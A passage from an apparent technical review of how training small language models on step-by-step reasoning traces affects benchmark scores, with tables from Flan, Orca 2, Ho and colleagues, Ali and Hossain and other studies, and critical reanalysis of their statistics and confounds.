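The 3B model gains more than the 11B model in step-by-step mode, but the 11B model gains more on the other two measures. The abstract gives the improvements as 4.34% for 3B and 2.60% for 11B, but the first figure is the gain in step-by-step mode and the second is the gain in the average. This makes it look as if the 3B model gained nearly twice as much from traces. When both models are measured in step-by-step mode, the gap is 0.7 points.

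The last row is probably the most useful to someone who will use the model, because they can choose whichever mode works better. Before the extra training, both models scored higher when they answered directly. Afterwards, the 3B model did better with steps, while the 11B model still did slightly better without them. On roughly 6,500 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the gains of 1.26 and 1.57 points are too close to tell which model benefited more.

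The Flan and CoT Collection papers also disagree about whether writing steps helps the original 3B Flan model. In Longpre and colleagues' test, writing steps raised its score by 7.7 points, from 26.2 to 33.9. In Kim and colleagues' test, it lowered the score by 3.1 points, from 37.14 to 34.06. The test sets differ slightly, but the scoring is a more likely cause. On multiple-choice tasks, Kim and colleagues counted the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model could not lose marks for an invalid answer. This removes most of the benefit of learning the answer format, and the remaining gain from traces is smaller.

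### Which tasks improved

In step-by-step mode, the 11B model's scores improved or stayed level on 17 of the 23 tasks the paper lists. Its score rose from 51.6% to 65.6% on evaluating true-or-false expressions, and from 32.4% to 44.6% on recommending a film.

The multi-step tasks are a mixed bag. One family asks the model to track objects as people swap them, much like the box swaps in Xin's experiment:

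| Objects to track | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.8% | 41.8% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 19.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 7 | 13.2% | 18.4% | 14.3% |

The traces improved the model's score on problems with three objects but barely changed it on problems with five. On problems with seven objects, the score rose by 5.2 points but was still only slightly above chance.

After training, the model did worse in step-by-step mode on logical deduction, which involves working out the order of several objects from clues. The score fell from 66.4% to 55.4% with three objects and from 57.6% to 52.4% with seven. The trained model solved 75.0% of the three-object problems when it answered directly, almost 20 points more than when it wrote out steps. Training on explanations had made it write steps that led it away from answers it would otherwise have got right.

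Training on traces can also improve a model's answers when it writes no steps at test time. Kim and colleagues trained T0, another 3B instruction-tuned model, on 644,000 traces and tested it on eleven language datasets covering tasks such as sentence completion and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its average score rose from 51.43 to 59.67 when it answered directly and to 60.08 when it wrote out steps first. Writing the steps out therefore added only about 0.4 points. On tests like these, which need little working, the extra training seems to have helped mainly by giving the model more practice on related tasks.

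Task variety mattered more than the number of examples. Flan-T5 scored higher on BIG-Bench Hard after training on 10,000 traces spread over all 1,060 tasks, about nine per task, than after training on 180,000 traces from the nine tasks that already had them, about 20,000 per task. But training on varied language tasks did not make the model good at mathematics. When Cheng, Li and colleagues later tested the 11B model in *ChainLM* (2024), it scored 1.5% on MATH and 26.2% on multiple-choice elementary mathematics, which is about chance level.

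### Gains in code and maths, losses elsewhere

Developers outside the large companies ran similar experiments on LLaMA-7B, Meta's open model from 2023. *Alpaca-CoT* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an open instruction-tuning project, combined about 52,000 general English instructions, 75,000 step-by-step examples and half a million Chinese instructions. The project page shows replies from models trained with and without the step-by-step examples. The model trained without them answers two numerical questions incorrectly, and the page concludes that such data is "essential". The comparison uses hand-picked replies and has no scores, so it can illustrate the effect but not measure it.

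The same group then measured this in *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They trained Bloom, a 7.1B multilingual model, with LoRA, which needs much less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The general data was 49,000 Chinese instructions with replies from GPT-4, to which they added nine step-by-step datasets machine-translated from English. If these were the same 75,000 examples as in *Alpaca-CoT*, they made up about three in five of the training examples, a much larger share than in Flan.

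One of their tests has 1,000 requests of ten kinds, and ChatGPT marks each reply from 0 to 1. These are the average marks as percentages:

| Kind of request | Questions | Untuned | General data | General data plus traces | Change from traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 38 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 60.8 | +7.1 |
| Maths | 75 | 26.0 | 36.8 | 41.7 | +4.9 |
| Brainstorming | 179 | 41.8 | 88.2 | 89.1 | +0.9 |
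| Open questions | 285 | 15.4 | 35.0 | 34.9 | −0.1 |
| Writing | 98 | 53.7 | 89.5 | 88.7 | −0.8 |
| Classification | 65 | 56.4 | 50.5 | 49.5 | −1.0 |
| Questions on a given text | 52 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 37.7 | −2.3 |
| Extraction | 37 | 58.0 | 44.1 | 41.6 | −2.5 |
| Rewriting | 131 | 74.1 | 82.9 | 80.4 | −2.5 |
| Summarising | 40 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 54.3 | −6.0 |
| Average of the ten | | 48.2 | 58.1 | 57.9 | −0.2 |

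Code and maths improved, seven of the other eight kinds of question got slightly worse, and the average barely changed. Maths gained more from the general data (10.8 points) than from the traces (4.9). This pattern makes sense for a small add-on that has to serve every purpose, but the differences rest on very few questions. The 7.1-point gain on 38 code questions amounts to fewer than three questions, and the maths gain amounts to fewer than four. If ChatGPT marked every reply right or wrong, a score of about 55% on 38 questions would have a standard error of 8 points. The loss on summarising, measured on 40 questions, is no more certain.

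The other test has 11,845 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, which is enough to make sampling error small. In the main results Si and colleagues show two figures for it, a jump in education from 13.63% to 21.56% and a rise in the four-subject average from 19.07% to 19.85%. Together those two figures imply trouble elsewhere. The average rose by 0.78 points, so the four changes add up to 3.1. Education alone contributed 7.9, so the other three subjects must have lost 4.8 points between them. The full results show how the loss was spread:

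| Subject | Questions | General data | General data plus traces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2,819 | 27.70% | 22.35% | −5.35 |
| Psychology | 2,000 | 17.35% | 23.05% | +5.70 |
| Law | 3,695 | 17.59% | 12.45% | −5.14 |
| Education | 3,331 | 13.63% | 21.56% | +7.93 |

Adding the traces raised history scores by 13.7 points and geography by 11.2, but mathematics by only 1.8 and physics by 2.4. This pattern doesn't fit well with Si and colleagues' interpretation of the education result, which is that many school subjects need step-by-step reasoning. The subject scores after training also average 20.3%, below the 21.56% reported for education as a whole.

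Most of these scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The marking accepts only a reply that exactly matches the right option's letter or text, and Si and colleagues attribute another model's high exam scores to its tendency to print only the letter. The traces may therefore have changed how often Bloom gave its answer in an accepted form, by different amounts in different subjects. This would be the same effect that seems to explain Flan's low scores on BIG-Bench Hard.

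Adding "think first, then decide" to each request at test time raised the code score a little further, to 62.9, but maths fell back to 39.5 and the ten-way average to 57.2.

### Equal shares of ten skills

In *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) varied the total amount of data while keeping the share of each skill fixed. They trained Chinese versions of LLaMA at 7B, 13B and 33B on equal parts of ten skills, including code, creative writing, biology, ethics and step-by-step mathematics, with 1 to 1,000 examples of each.

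The skills improved at different rates. Code, biology and history kept improving with more data and larger models, while creative writing levelled off early, and ethics and role-play hardly changed. Skills that draw on academic knowledge were the most sensitive to model size, and according to Song and colleagues they benefit less from training on the other skills. Dividing a fixed number of examples equally among the skills is therefore unlikely to be the best approach, since skills that have stopped improving would get as many examples as those that still can.

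Unlike Flan's ablation, the design measures each skill's growth separately, so it can reveal a gain in one skill that a flat average would obscure. But the data for all ten skills grew in step, so the experiment can't show how doubling only the mathematical traces would affect the other nine.

### Training recipes that mix several strategies

Microsoft's Orca 2 used a more ambitious training mixture. Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) argue in *Orca 2* that a small model should learn when to reason step by step as well as how. A large model such as GPT-4 may be able to answer a question immediately when a small one needs to work through it, so copying the large model's style can teach the small one the wrong approach.

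They sorted 1,448 Flan tasks into 126 groups and wrote instructions for the teacher that suited each group. One might ask for step-by-step work, another for recalling facts before answering, and another for a direct answer. They then replaced these detailed instructions with one generic message in the student's training data, a technique they call prompt erasing. The student sees a question and a reply in a suitable style, but not the instruction that produced the reply, so it has to learn to choose a style based on the question. *Kakugo* instead used an explicit instruction to turn on step-by-step reasoning.

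Training started from Llama 2 at 7B and 13B and went through three stages:

1. One pass over the Flan data.
2. Three passes over 5 million replies from ChatGPT.
3. Four passes over 1 million replies from GPT-4 and 817,000 new examples, which included about 160,000 maths problems.

The table compares the 13B model with two others built on the same Llama 2 base. MT-Bench tests conversation, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of ten.

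| 13B model | GSM8K | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 25.1% | 49.1% | 6.64 |
| WizardLM | 48.6% | 42.8% | 6.36 |
| Orca 2 | 59.1% | 57.7% | 6.15 |
| Orca 2 with the generic training message | 65.7% | 59.3% | 5.72 |

Orca 2 is well ahead on reasoning and knowledge and slightly behind in conversation. The 7B version reached 47.2% on GSM8K, or 55.7% with a generic message that only asks the model to be careful, helpful and ethical. The message raised scores by 6.6 points on GSM8K at 13B and 12.9 points on DROP, a reading test that needs arithmetic, but lowered them by 7.5 points on ARC's easier set of school science questions. These changes are larger than most of the gains other studies attribute to adding traces.

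The three models in the table differ in the amount of data, the teacher, the choice of tasks and the mixture of reply styles. The Orca 2 data also included GSM8K's training questions, as did the data for many competing models. The result shows that a broad training recipe that includes traces can make a 13B model much better at reasoning, but not how much of the improvement comes from the traces or from teaching several strategies instead of one.

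*LogiCoT* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more specialised dataset of 68,983 logical reasoning examples written by GPT-4, which was given the correct answers and, where they existed, correct chains of reasoning. Three annotators rated 200 of the chains at 4.5 to 4.9 out of 5 for relevance, coherence, completeness and faithfulness. Over half of the examples (54%) ask the model only to translate a sentence into logical notation or make a single inference. Liu and colleagues report large improvements for LLaMA-7B over other instruction-tuned models on logic tests and general exams. The comparison is again between whole training recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the LogiCoT examples.

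### The make-up of the traces themselves

The step-by-step part of a mixture also has its own proportions of different kinds of examples. Cheng and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite existing reasoning examples to make them harder, more varied or more detailed, and kept the rewrites that three large models voted successful. They trained Llama 2-Chat at 7B and 13B on the resulting 44,335 examples, which cover common sense, mathematics, science and symbol manipulation. They added no general instructions because the starting models were already chat assistants.

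| Test | Llama 2-Chat 7B | After training on traces |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Elementary maths (from MMLU) | 24.9% | 33.3% |
| School science (ScienceQA) | 28.9% | 42.2% |
| Counting objects | 33.5% | 46.0% |
| Choosing a related phrase | 56.3% | 82.5% |

The largest gain, 26 points, is on choosing a related phrase, which needs no multi-step working and belongs to none of the four training categories. That test has only 80 questions, but the gain is still large. The competition maths score rose 1.4 points and stayed below 4%. Broad step-by-step data once again improved results on easy multiple-choice questions much more than on hard problems.

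Cheng and colleagues then left out one category of traces at a time at 7B. Removing the maths traces lowered elementary maths from 33.3% to 30.7%, about ten of its 378 questions, and CommonsenseQA from 65.8% to 52.8%. Removing the science traces hurt elementary maths more than removing the maths traces did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that science and common-sense questions draw on shared knowledge. That may explain part of the pattern, but not why removing the maths traces lowered CommonsenseQA, since a model seems unlikely to learn common sense chiefly from equations. Differences between single training runs, or in how reliably the model states its answer, seem likelier explanations.

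### How the starting model changes the result

The models in these experiments had to learn to write out their steps. Kim and colleagues found that Flan-T5 and other small models often wrote no reasoning, even after the prompt "Let's think step by step", so they forced every reply to contain at least eight tokens of reasoning. Training on traces could raise such a model's score just by teaching it to write out steps and finish with a readable answer.

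Most current small models already write out their reasoning step by step, and some come close to the maximum score on GSM8K when they do. Adding short grade-school traces to the training data of such a model would probably produce a much smaller gain than the 7 to 12 points that the Flan experiments found on reasoning tests. Any large gain would have to come on harder problems, where the model's steps are still unreliable.

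Reasoning traces have also grown longer, so the same share of examples now makes up a larger share of the training tokens. The CoT Collection left out tasks with long outputs because its training replies could not exceed 512 tokens, far fewer than many long traces contain today. If one example in ten is a 3,000-token trace and the rest are 300-token chat replies, the traces make up 53% of the reply tokens. If only one example in a hundred is such a trace, they still make up 9%.

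## Training on steps compared with training on answers alone

Adding step-by-step examples usually adds questions too, so the mixture experiments can't show whether a model learned from the steps or from the extra practice. A matched comparison separates these effects by training a second copy of the student model on the same questions with only the answers.

The two copies still aren't perfectly matched, because the one trained on traces gets far more training text from each question. It also writes out steps when tested, while the other copy answers immediately.

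Ali and Hossain warn that the apparent effect can reverse if one copy of the model is scored with greedy decoding and the other with random sampling, or if the loss includes the question's tokens for only one of them.

### Twelve tasks in 2022

Ho and colleagues ran the comparison on twelve tasks. Their GPT-3 teacher solved each training question once. The students were GPT-3 models with 0.3B, 1.3B and 6.7B parameters. These are the scores of the 6.7B student:

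| Task | Guessing | Answers only | Steps | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out dates | 17% | 14.4% | 60.4% | +46 |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 33% | 33.8% | 64.4% | +31 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 50% | 72.0% | 98.7% | +27 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 0% | 32.7% | 52.7% | +20 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 0% | 15.0% | 33.3% | +18 |
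| AQUA (multiple-choice algebra) | 20% | 15.4% | 24.0% | +9 |
| GSM8K | 0% | 6.1% | 6.8% | +1 |
| SingleEq (simple word problems) | 0% | 24.3% | 20.4% | −4 |
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 0% | 25.2% | 21.0% | −4 |
| SVAMP (reworded simple problems) | 0% | 20.7% | 12.7% | −8 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no general knowledge) | 50% | 65.2% | 55.0% | −10 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 76.2% | 56.8% | −19 |

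The five clear wins for training on steps are on tasks that break into a chain of easy steps. SingleEq, AddSub and SVAMP include many problems with a single operation, so a trace has little to break up. In one example, a park has 33 walnut trees and workers plant 44 more. The student model restates the problem correctly but answers 83 instead of 77.

The student trained on the teacher's explanations had a further disadvantage on the two knowledge tasks, because the teacher scored only 61.8% on CommonsenseQA and 53.6% on StrategyQA. The answer-only student learned from the datasets' own answers and beat the teacher on both.

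The comparison is also uneven because the students trained on steps had fewer training questions. Answer-only training needs no teacher, but step-by-step training left out every question that the teacher got wrong. That left 170 of the 258 training questions on dates, and fewer than half of those in GSM8K. The students trained on steps therefore did better on dates with a third fewer questions.

The benefit of training on steps also depends on model size. On MultiArith, training on steps beat training on answers alone only at 6.7B. At 0.3B the scores were 6.1% with steps and 8.9% without, and at 1.3B they were 13.3% and 17.8%. On date questions, the score with steps rose from 17% at 0.3B, which is the guessing rate, to 39% at 1.3B and 60% at 6.7B. The smallest students apparently couldn't carry out the steps they had learned to write.

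All this suggests that steps help when a task needs several dependent operations and the student can already do each one. The formula for compounding errors makes the idea more exact. Suppose a task takes N steps, the student gets each one right with probability r, and a student trained on answers alone gets a fraction D of the questions right. Training on steps then wins when

r^N > D, or equivalently r > D^(1/N)

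If a CommonsenseQA question takes two steps, a student trained on steps must get each one right more than 87% of the time to beat the 76.2% that answer-only training gives. On a four-step GSM8K problem it needs only 50% per step, but the 6.7B student's score of 6.8% implies that it manages only about 51%. In one wrong GSM8K answer, for example, it correctly gives a dog's weight as 20 pounds, then writes that a quarter of 20 is 2 and that 44 times 2 is 44.

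In the same study, Ho and colleagues also trained open GPT-2, T5 and Flan-T5 models with 60 million to 774 million parameters, and not all of them gained as much from training on steps. Flan-T5 with 700 million parameters scored 82.9% on dates after training on answers and 84.7% after training on steps, a gain of 1.8 points compared with 46 for GPT-3. Ho and colleagues suspect that the architecture explains the difference. In T5 models, each token of the question can draw on the tokens before and after it, while in GPT-style models it can draw only on those before it. Writing out steps may partly make up for that limit by repeating the key information. Most small open models today are GPT-style, so the GPT-3 results are more relevant.

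Oddly, the 60-million-parameter T5 model scored 94.2% at tracking shuffled objects after training on answers alone, while the 220-million and 700-million-parameter versions stayed near the guessing rate. Ho and colleagues report the best test score from 20 passes over the data and say that scores varied a lot between passes, so some of these differences may be luck.

Many of the twelve datasets also reuse question templates. When Ho and colleagues put all questions from the same template in either the training set or the test set, the accuracy of the 6.7B student trained on steps fell from 34.4% to 21.4% on MultiArith and from 60.4% to 49.1% on dates. They ran this check only on students trained on steps, but students trained on answers alone could well rely on templates even more.

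The 6.7B student reached 53.3% on MultiArith and 30.3% on SVAMP when trained on 64 different traces per question, an option that answer-only training doesn't have. Answer-only training had previously scored higher on both benchmarks. This is a good practical reason to train on traces, but the two methods no longer have the same training budget.

### Bangla problems like the training ones

Ali and Hossain's comparison on Bangla mathematics is much better controlled. The GPT-5.4 traces average 54 words. The researchers discarded or regenerated any with a wrong final answer and checked a sample by hand. The four students were:

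- Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct
- a 7B Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces
- Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model from the French company Mistral
- GanitLLM-4B, the smallest of the four.

These are the results on the 291 held-out questions from the same collection as the training data:

| Model | Untuned | Answers only | Steps | Steps minus answers | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
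| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.1% | 49.5% | 47.4% | −2.1 | −8.6 to +4.8 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.2% | 47.1% | 44.0% | −3.1 | −10.3 to +4.1 | 0.45 |
| Mathstral-7B | 6.2% | 48.8% | 43.6% | −5.2 | −12.0 to +1.7 | 0.17 |
| GanitLLM-4B | 12.4% | 29.6% | 48.1% | +18.6 | +12.0 to +24.7 | < 0.0001 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one of the two copies got right. GanitLLM had 100 of these, and the difference in accuracy implies that the step-by-step copy got 77 of them right. Qwen also had 100, split 47 to 53, so its two copies disagreed on a third of the test even though their total scores were nearly equal.

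Ali and Hossain conclude that the benefit depends on capability, because steps helped only the model that was weak to begin with. But they measure weakness by the answer-only score, which they also subtract to calculate the gain from steps. All four models scored between 43.6% and 48.1% after training on steps, so nearly all the variation in the gain comes from the answer-only scores. Any model with a low answer-only score would appear to gain a lot from steps.

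The untuned scores don't support the study's conclusion either. Mathstral scored 6.2% before tuning, about half of GanitLLM's score, but training on steps gave it no advantage over training on answers alone. GanitLLM is also the only 4B model in the study. Smaller models may be worse at answering without writing out the steps, which would explain GanitLLM's 29.6%, but one model isn't enough to establish a pattern.

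The intervals also show only how the result would vary with other test questions. They leave out variation between training runs, which is an important source of error. The 11.0-point deficit in the second Qwen run lies outside the interval from the first, and its p-value is 0.0001. GanitLLM's 18.6-point difference is probably too large for variation of that size to erase, but we can conclude very little from the small differences for the other models.

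### Textbook problems from another source

The second test used problems from Bangladeshi school textbooks for grades 6 to 8. Ali and Hossain checked these against all the training problems for exact matches, close matches, and matches with the numbers masked, which would reveal reused templates. They found one match, which was a false alarm.

| Model | Untuned | Answers only | Steps | Answers minus untuned | Steps minus answers |
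|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.8% | 46.5% | 66.7% | −22.2 | +20.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.6% | 37.7% | 65.8% | −20.9 | +28.1 |
| GanitLLM-4B | 67.2% | 45.1% | 72.1% | −22.1 | +27.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 25.7% | 26.2% | 49.8% | +0.5 | +23.6 |

All four models scored 20 to 28 points higher when trained on steps than when trained on answers alone, with p-values below 0.0001. For DeepSeek, GanitLLM and Qwen, most of the gap arose because answer-only training lowered each model's score by more than 20 points. Compared with the untuned models, training on steps raised DeepSeek's score by 7.3 points and GanitLLM's by 4.9, and lowered Qwen's by 2.1. For Mathstral, most of the gap came from improvement after training on steps.

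The textbook problems come with a count of the reasoning steps they need, which makes it possible to test the idea about dependent operations directly. This table shows the lead of the step-by-step copy in points:

| Model | 1 step (145 questions) | 2 steps (173) | 3 steps (101) | 4 steps (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.8 | 12.7 | 36.7 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 12.5 | 33.5 | 41.6 | 58.4 |
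| GanitLLM-4B | 18.0 | 26.6 | 39.6 | 50.0 |
| Mathstral-7B | 22.1 | 24.3 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

For three of the models, the lead on three-step problems is more than twice the lead on one-step problems. The length of the answer makes no such difference. Qwen's lead is about 17 points for both one-digit and three-digit answers. The lead therefore depends on the number of operations, not the size of the numbers.

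Mathstral's lead stays flat from one step to three because its accuracy with steps also falls, from 54.5% to 38.6%. It is the weakest model on these problems and may make too many errors along the way to benefit more from longer solutions.

One-step problems don't fit this idea, because a single operation leaves nothing to spread out. Training on steps still beats training on answers alone by 12 to 22 points on them, whereas in the 2022 results answer-only training did better on this kind of problem. Steps may help because even a one-step problem takes some reading, and a trace gives the model room to restate the question before calculating.

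The number of steps in a problem also helps explain the damage from answer-only training. The DeepSeek model's score on one-step problems barely changed, from 51.0% untuned to 50.3% after training on answers, but its score on three-step problems fell from 54.5% to 22.8%. If the model had lost its mathematical ability, it would have done worse on both. More likely, it had learned to answer immediately, since its replies on the held-out questions averaged 7 tokens, compared with 373 for the copy trained on steps. The answer-only model may still have the ability, and prompting it to write out its working could test this.

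It is less clear why answering immediately worked so well on the held-out questions, where these 7B models scored 47% to 49%. Ali and Hossain removed duplicate problems from that collection, but they describe the masked-number check only for the textbook set. If the held-out questions share templates with the training questions, an answer-only model could learn the patterns, as may have happened in the 2022 datasets.

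Two of the researchers also graded the reasoning in a sample of replies, and an outside expert settled disagreements. On a scale from 0 to 2, the logic of the replies averaged 1.00 for the untuned model and 0.94 for the model trained on steps, which is no real difference. The language changed much more, as the untuned model wrote 99% of its replies mainly in English and the trained one wrote 92% mainly in Bangla.

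Graders also found many right answers with faulty reasoning. Ali and Hossain describe these as 15.4% of correct answers, but their breakdown shows they were 15.4% of all replies. Only half of all replies were correct, so the share among correct answers is about 31%. Training on traces taught the students to write readable solutions in the right language, but did not noticeably improve their logic.

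### Grade-school and competition mathematics

A much larger gap on GSM8K than Ho and colleagues found comes from research on a different question, how AI companies can stop others from copying their models by training on the output. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on answers alone and on reasoning from three commercial models. These companies hide the full reasoning and show a summary, so the traces are summaries. The scores are averages over three training runs:

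| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The untuned model scored so low on GSM8K that it was probably failing to give its answers in the required form. Comparing the trained models with it would therefore overstate the effect of training. The copy trained only on answers had learned the form and still solved only 3.4% of the problems, so the remaining 48 to 51 points come from learning to write steps and using them.

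This pattern fits the inequality. With D at 3.4% and four steps, training on traces beats training on answers alone if the student's reliability per step is above about 43%, and a score of 54.8% implies about 86%. The GPT-3 student of 2022 was twice the size but reached about 51%. Both models could copy the form of a worked solution, but the newer one could also do the arithmetic.

The traces added between 0.8 and 5.1 points to the answer-only score on MATH. Most of the improvement came from answer-only training, which added 10.2 points, although Allouah and colleagues write that "the same pattern holds" on MATH. The 0.8-point gain from Gemini's traces could be due to chance, even with 5,000 test problems.

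Competition problems need more steps than grade-school ones, so a rule based only on the number of operations would predict a larger gain. The other part of the condition, accuracy on each step, can explain the result. If a MATH problem takes eight steps, training on traces works better than training on answers alone only when the student gets more than 76% of the steps right, and the steps are harder than in grade-school problems. The 3B model's best score of 16.3% would imply that it gets about 80% of them right.

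That explanation is untested, though, because nobody measured how reliable the individual steps were. It is also odd that the same student model, trained on answers alone, scores three times as high on MATH, the harder test. Perhaps more MATH answers are easy to guess or to recall from pretraining. Whatever the reason, a higher answer-only score leaves less for the steps to add.

### Scientific argument

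In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B on seven tasks drawn from research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the reasoning traces. It was given each correct answer and justified it in two to four sentences without naming the label. A second copy of the model was trained on the same examples without the traces.

| Task | Untuned | Answers only | Steps |
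|---|---|---|---|
| Claim detection: which sentences make a testable claim? | 6.5% | 48.3% | 93.5% |
| Evidence detection: does a sentence support or contradict a claim, or neither? | 12.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Evidence classification: does the evidence support or refute the claim? | 19.5% | 59.8% | 65.0% |
| Stance detection: does an author agree with a reviewer or dispute the point? | 16.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% |

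The high scores on evidence detection mean almost nothing, because the right label is "neither" in 98% of the examples and a model can get about 98% by always giving that answer. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona therefore also report the F1 score, which gives credit for finding the rare labels. It was 32.9 out of 100 without traces and 32.5 with them. If F1 is the plain average over the three labels, a model that never correctly identified a supporting or contradicting sentence would get scores like these. Neither copy of the model learned the task, so the results can't show whether training on steps helps.

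Claim detection gained 45 points, which is harder to explain. The model reads a numbered list of sentences and has to name all those that make a testable claim. The judgements don't build on one another as the steps of a sum do, but errors still compound because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. It may be enough for a gain that a question needs several operations and all have to be right, even if none depends on another.

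A more mundane explanation is also possible. The answer-only copy's accuracy (48.3%) and F1 (51.9) are almost equal. If most of its lists had been partly right, F1 would be well above accuracy, as it is for the untuned 3B model (F1 41.1, accuracy 24.5%), so most lists must have been either fully right or useless.

The same thing seems to have happened on a task that requires a written answer based on several passages. All three measures of similarity to a human-written answer fell by about half without traces, one of them from 86.9 to 43.4. Even a poor but fluent answer usually scores well above 43 on that measure, so about half of the replies were probably empty or unreadable. If so, the 1B model learned from the traces partly how to produce a usable reply at all.

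Training on traces made no difference when the model wrote replies to reviewers, summarised reviews or detected stance. On stance detection, both copies of the model scored below the 33% expected from guessing. After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the better of several replies, the copy trained on traces rose to 51.5%, while the copy trained on answers alone stayed at 20.0%. For this task, the traces seem to have helped mainly by giving the later training something to improve.

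### Common-sense questions with two kinds of teacher

Ranaldi and Freitas (2024), in *Aligning Large and Small Language Models via Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that step-by-step training helps on common-sense questions, whereas the 2022 results suggest that it hurts. They trained two copies each of the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 on replies from a larger model, one on replies to an ordinary prompt and the other on replies to "Let's think step by step". The copies trained on step-by-step replies did better throughout.

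Their plain copy isn't quite an answer-only copy, since a chat model may include explanations without being prompted for them. It was also trained on the teacher's answers, including wrong ones, whereas the answer-only students of 2022 were trained on the correct answers in the dataset. That difference could reverse the result on common-sense questions, because a plain student can outdo its teacher only if it is trained on better labels.

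Ranaldi and Freitas also compared a teacher from the student's own family, Llama-2-70B, with an outside one, GPT-3.5. These are the scores for the 7B student after training on step-by-step replies and testing on the same kind of question:

| Test | Untuned | GPT-3.5 as teacher | Llama-2-70B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 53.6% | 72.9% | 75.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.6% | 78.2% | 81.8% |
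| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 61.6% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.5% | 70.5% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 68.2% | 77.1% | 77.7% |
| MultiArith | 69.5% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

The teacher from the student's own model family was ahead by 1.8 to 3.6 points on the common-sense and science tests and by about half a point on the two arithmetic tests. The arithmetic differences are too small to be meaningful. Text from a model in the same family may be easier for the student to imitate.

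The scores in the GSM8K column are comparable only with one another, because the questions or the scoring must differ from those used elsewhere. The untuned 7B Llama 2 model scores 68.2%, which is very high for that model, and the 13B chat model scores 65.6%, far above the 25.1% that the Orca 2 researchers measured for it.

In Ranaldi and Freitas's experiments, training the 7B model on PIQA lowered its GSM8K score from 68.2% to about 61%, and training on SIQA lowered it to about 63%, with either teacher. These mathematics results contradict their claim that the trained models consistently beat the untuned ones, even on kinds of question they hadn't trained on.

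### Industrial maintenance

The last comparison uses a task that depends mostly on knowledge. Lin, Patel and Constantinides (*Fine-Tuned Thoughts*, 2025) trained three 8B models to answer multiple-choice questions about machinery, such as which sensor can give early warning of a particular fault. They generated about 6,200 training questions without any source documents, and three large models voted on the correct answers. Mistral Large then wrote the reasoning traces. They tested the trained models on 2,667 questions based on international engineering standards.

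| Student | Untuned | Answers only | Steps | Steps paired with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1% | 45.9% | 51.1% | 37.8% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 24.1% | 33.0% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 26.4% | 51.8% | 44.0% | 22.7% |

Llama and Granite each scored about 5 points higher with traces, and Ministral scored 7.8 points lower. Lin and colleagues say Ministral "improves slightly" without traces and call Llama's 5.2-point change moderate, but Ministral's change was the largest of the three. With this many questions, a 5-point difference is too large to come from the choice of test questions.

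Some of the improvement over the untuned models has nothing to do with reasoning. More than half of the untuned Ministral's replies picked several options, which counts as wrong. After training on steps, only a fifth did.

When Lin and colleagues paired the traces with wrong final answers, all three students performed worse than before training. The answer is a tiny part of the text in each example, but the students evidently learned a great deal from it.

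Picking the right sensor is mostly recall, so the idea that steps help with problems requiring several operations predicts little benefit here. Ministral's results fit that prediction, but Llama's and Granite's don't. Their gains may not be very stable, though. Lin and colleagues made two other sets of traces with slightly different prompts, one of which told the teacher to think as a reliability engineer. Llama scored 47.0% with one set and 43.9% with the other, which is 1.1 points above and 2.0 points below its answer-only score. Rewording the teacher's prompt changed Llama's score by up to 7 points, more than removing the traces did. Granite stayed ahead of its answer-only score with all three sets of traces, and Ministral stayed behind.

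## Short and long traces at different model sizes

A developer who decides to train a model on steps still has to choose how long the traces should be. The usual measure for this choice is the long-trace gap:

long-trace gap = accuracy after long-trace training − accuracy after short-trace training

Researchers train two copies of the same student model on the same questions, one with short traces and the other with long traces. A positive gap means the long traces worked better.

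### A gap that changes sign with size

Li and colleagues measured the gap for ten Qwen2.5 and Llama student models, ranging from 0.5B to 70B. The questions came from the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruct model, wrote the short traces, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same developer, wrote the long ones. Li and colleagues averaged accuracy over five tests: GSM8K, MATH, AIME, the easier school competition AMC, and the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench.

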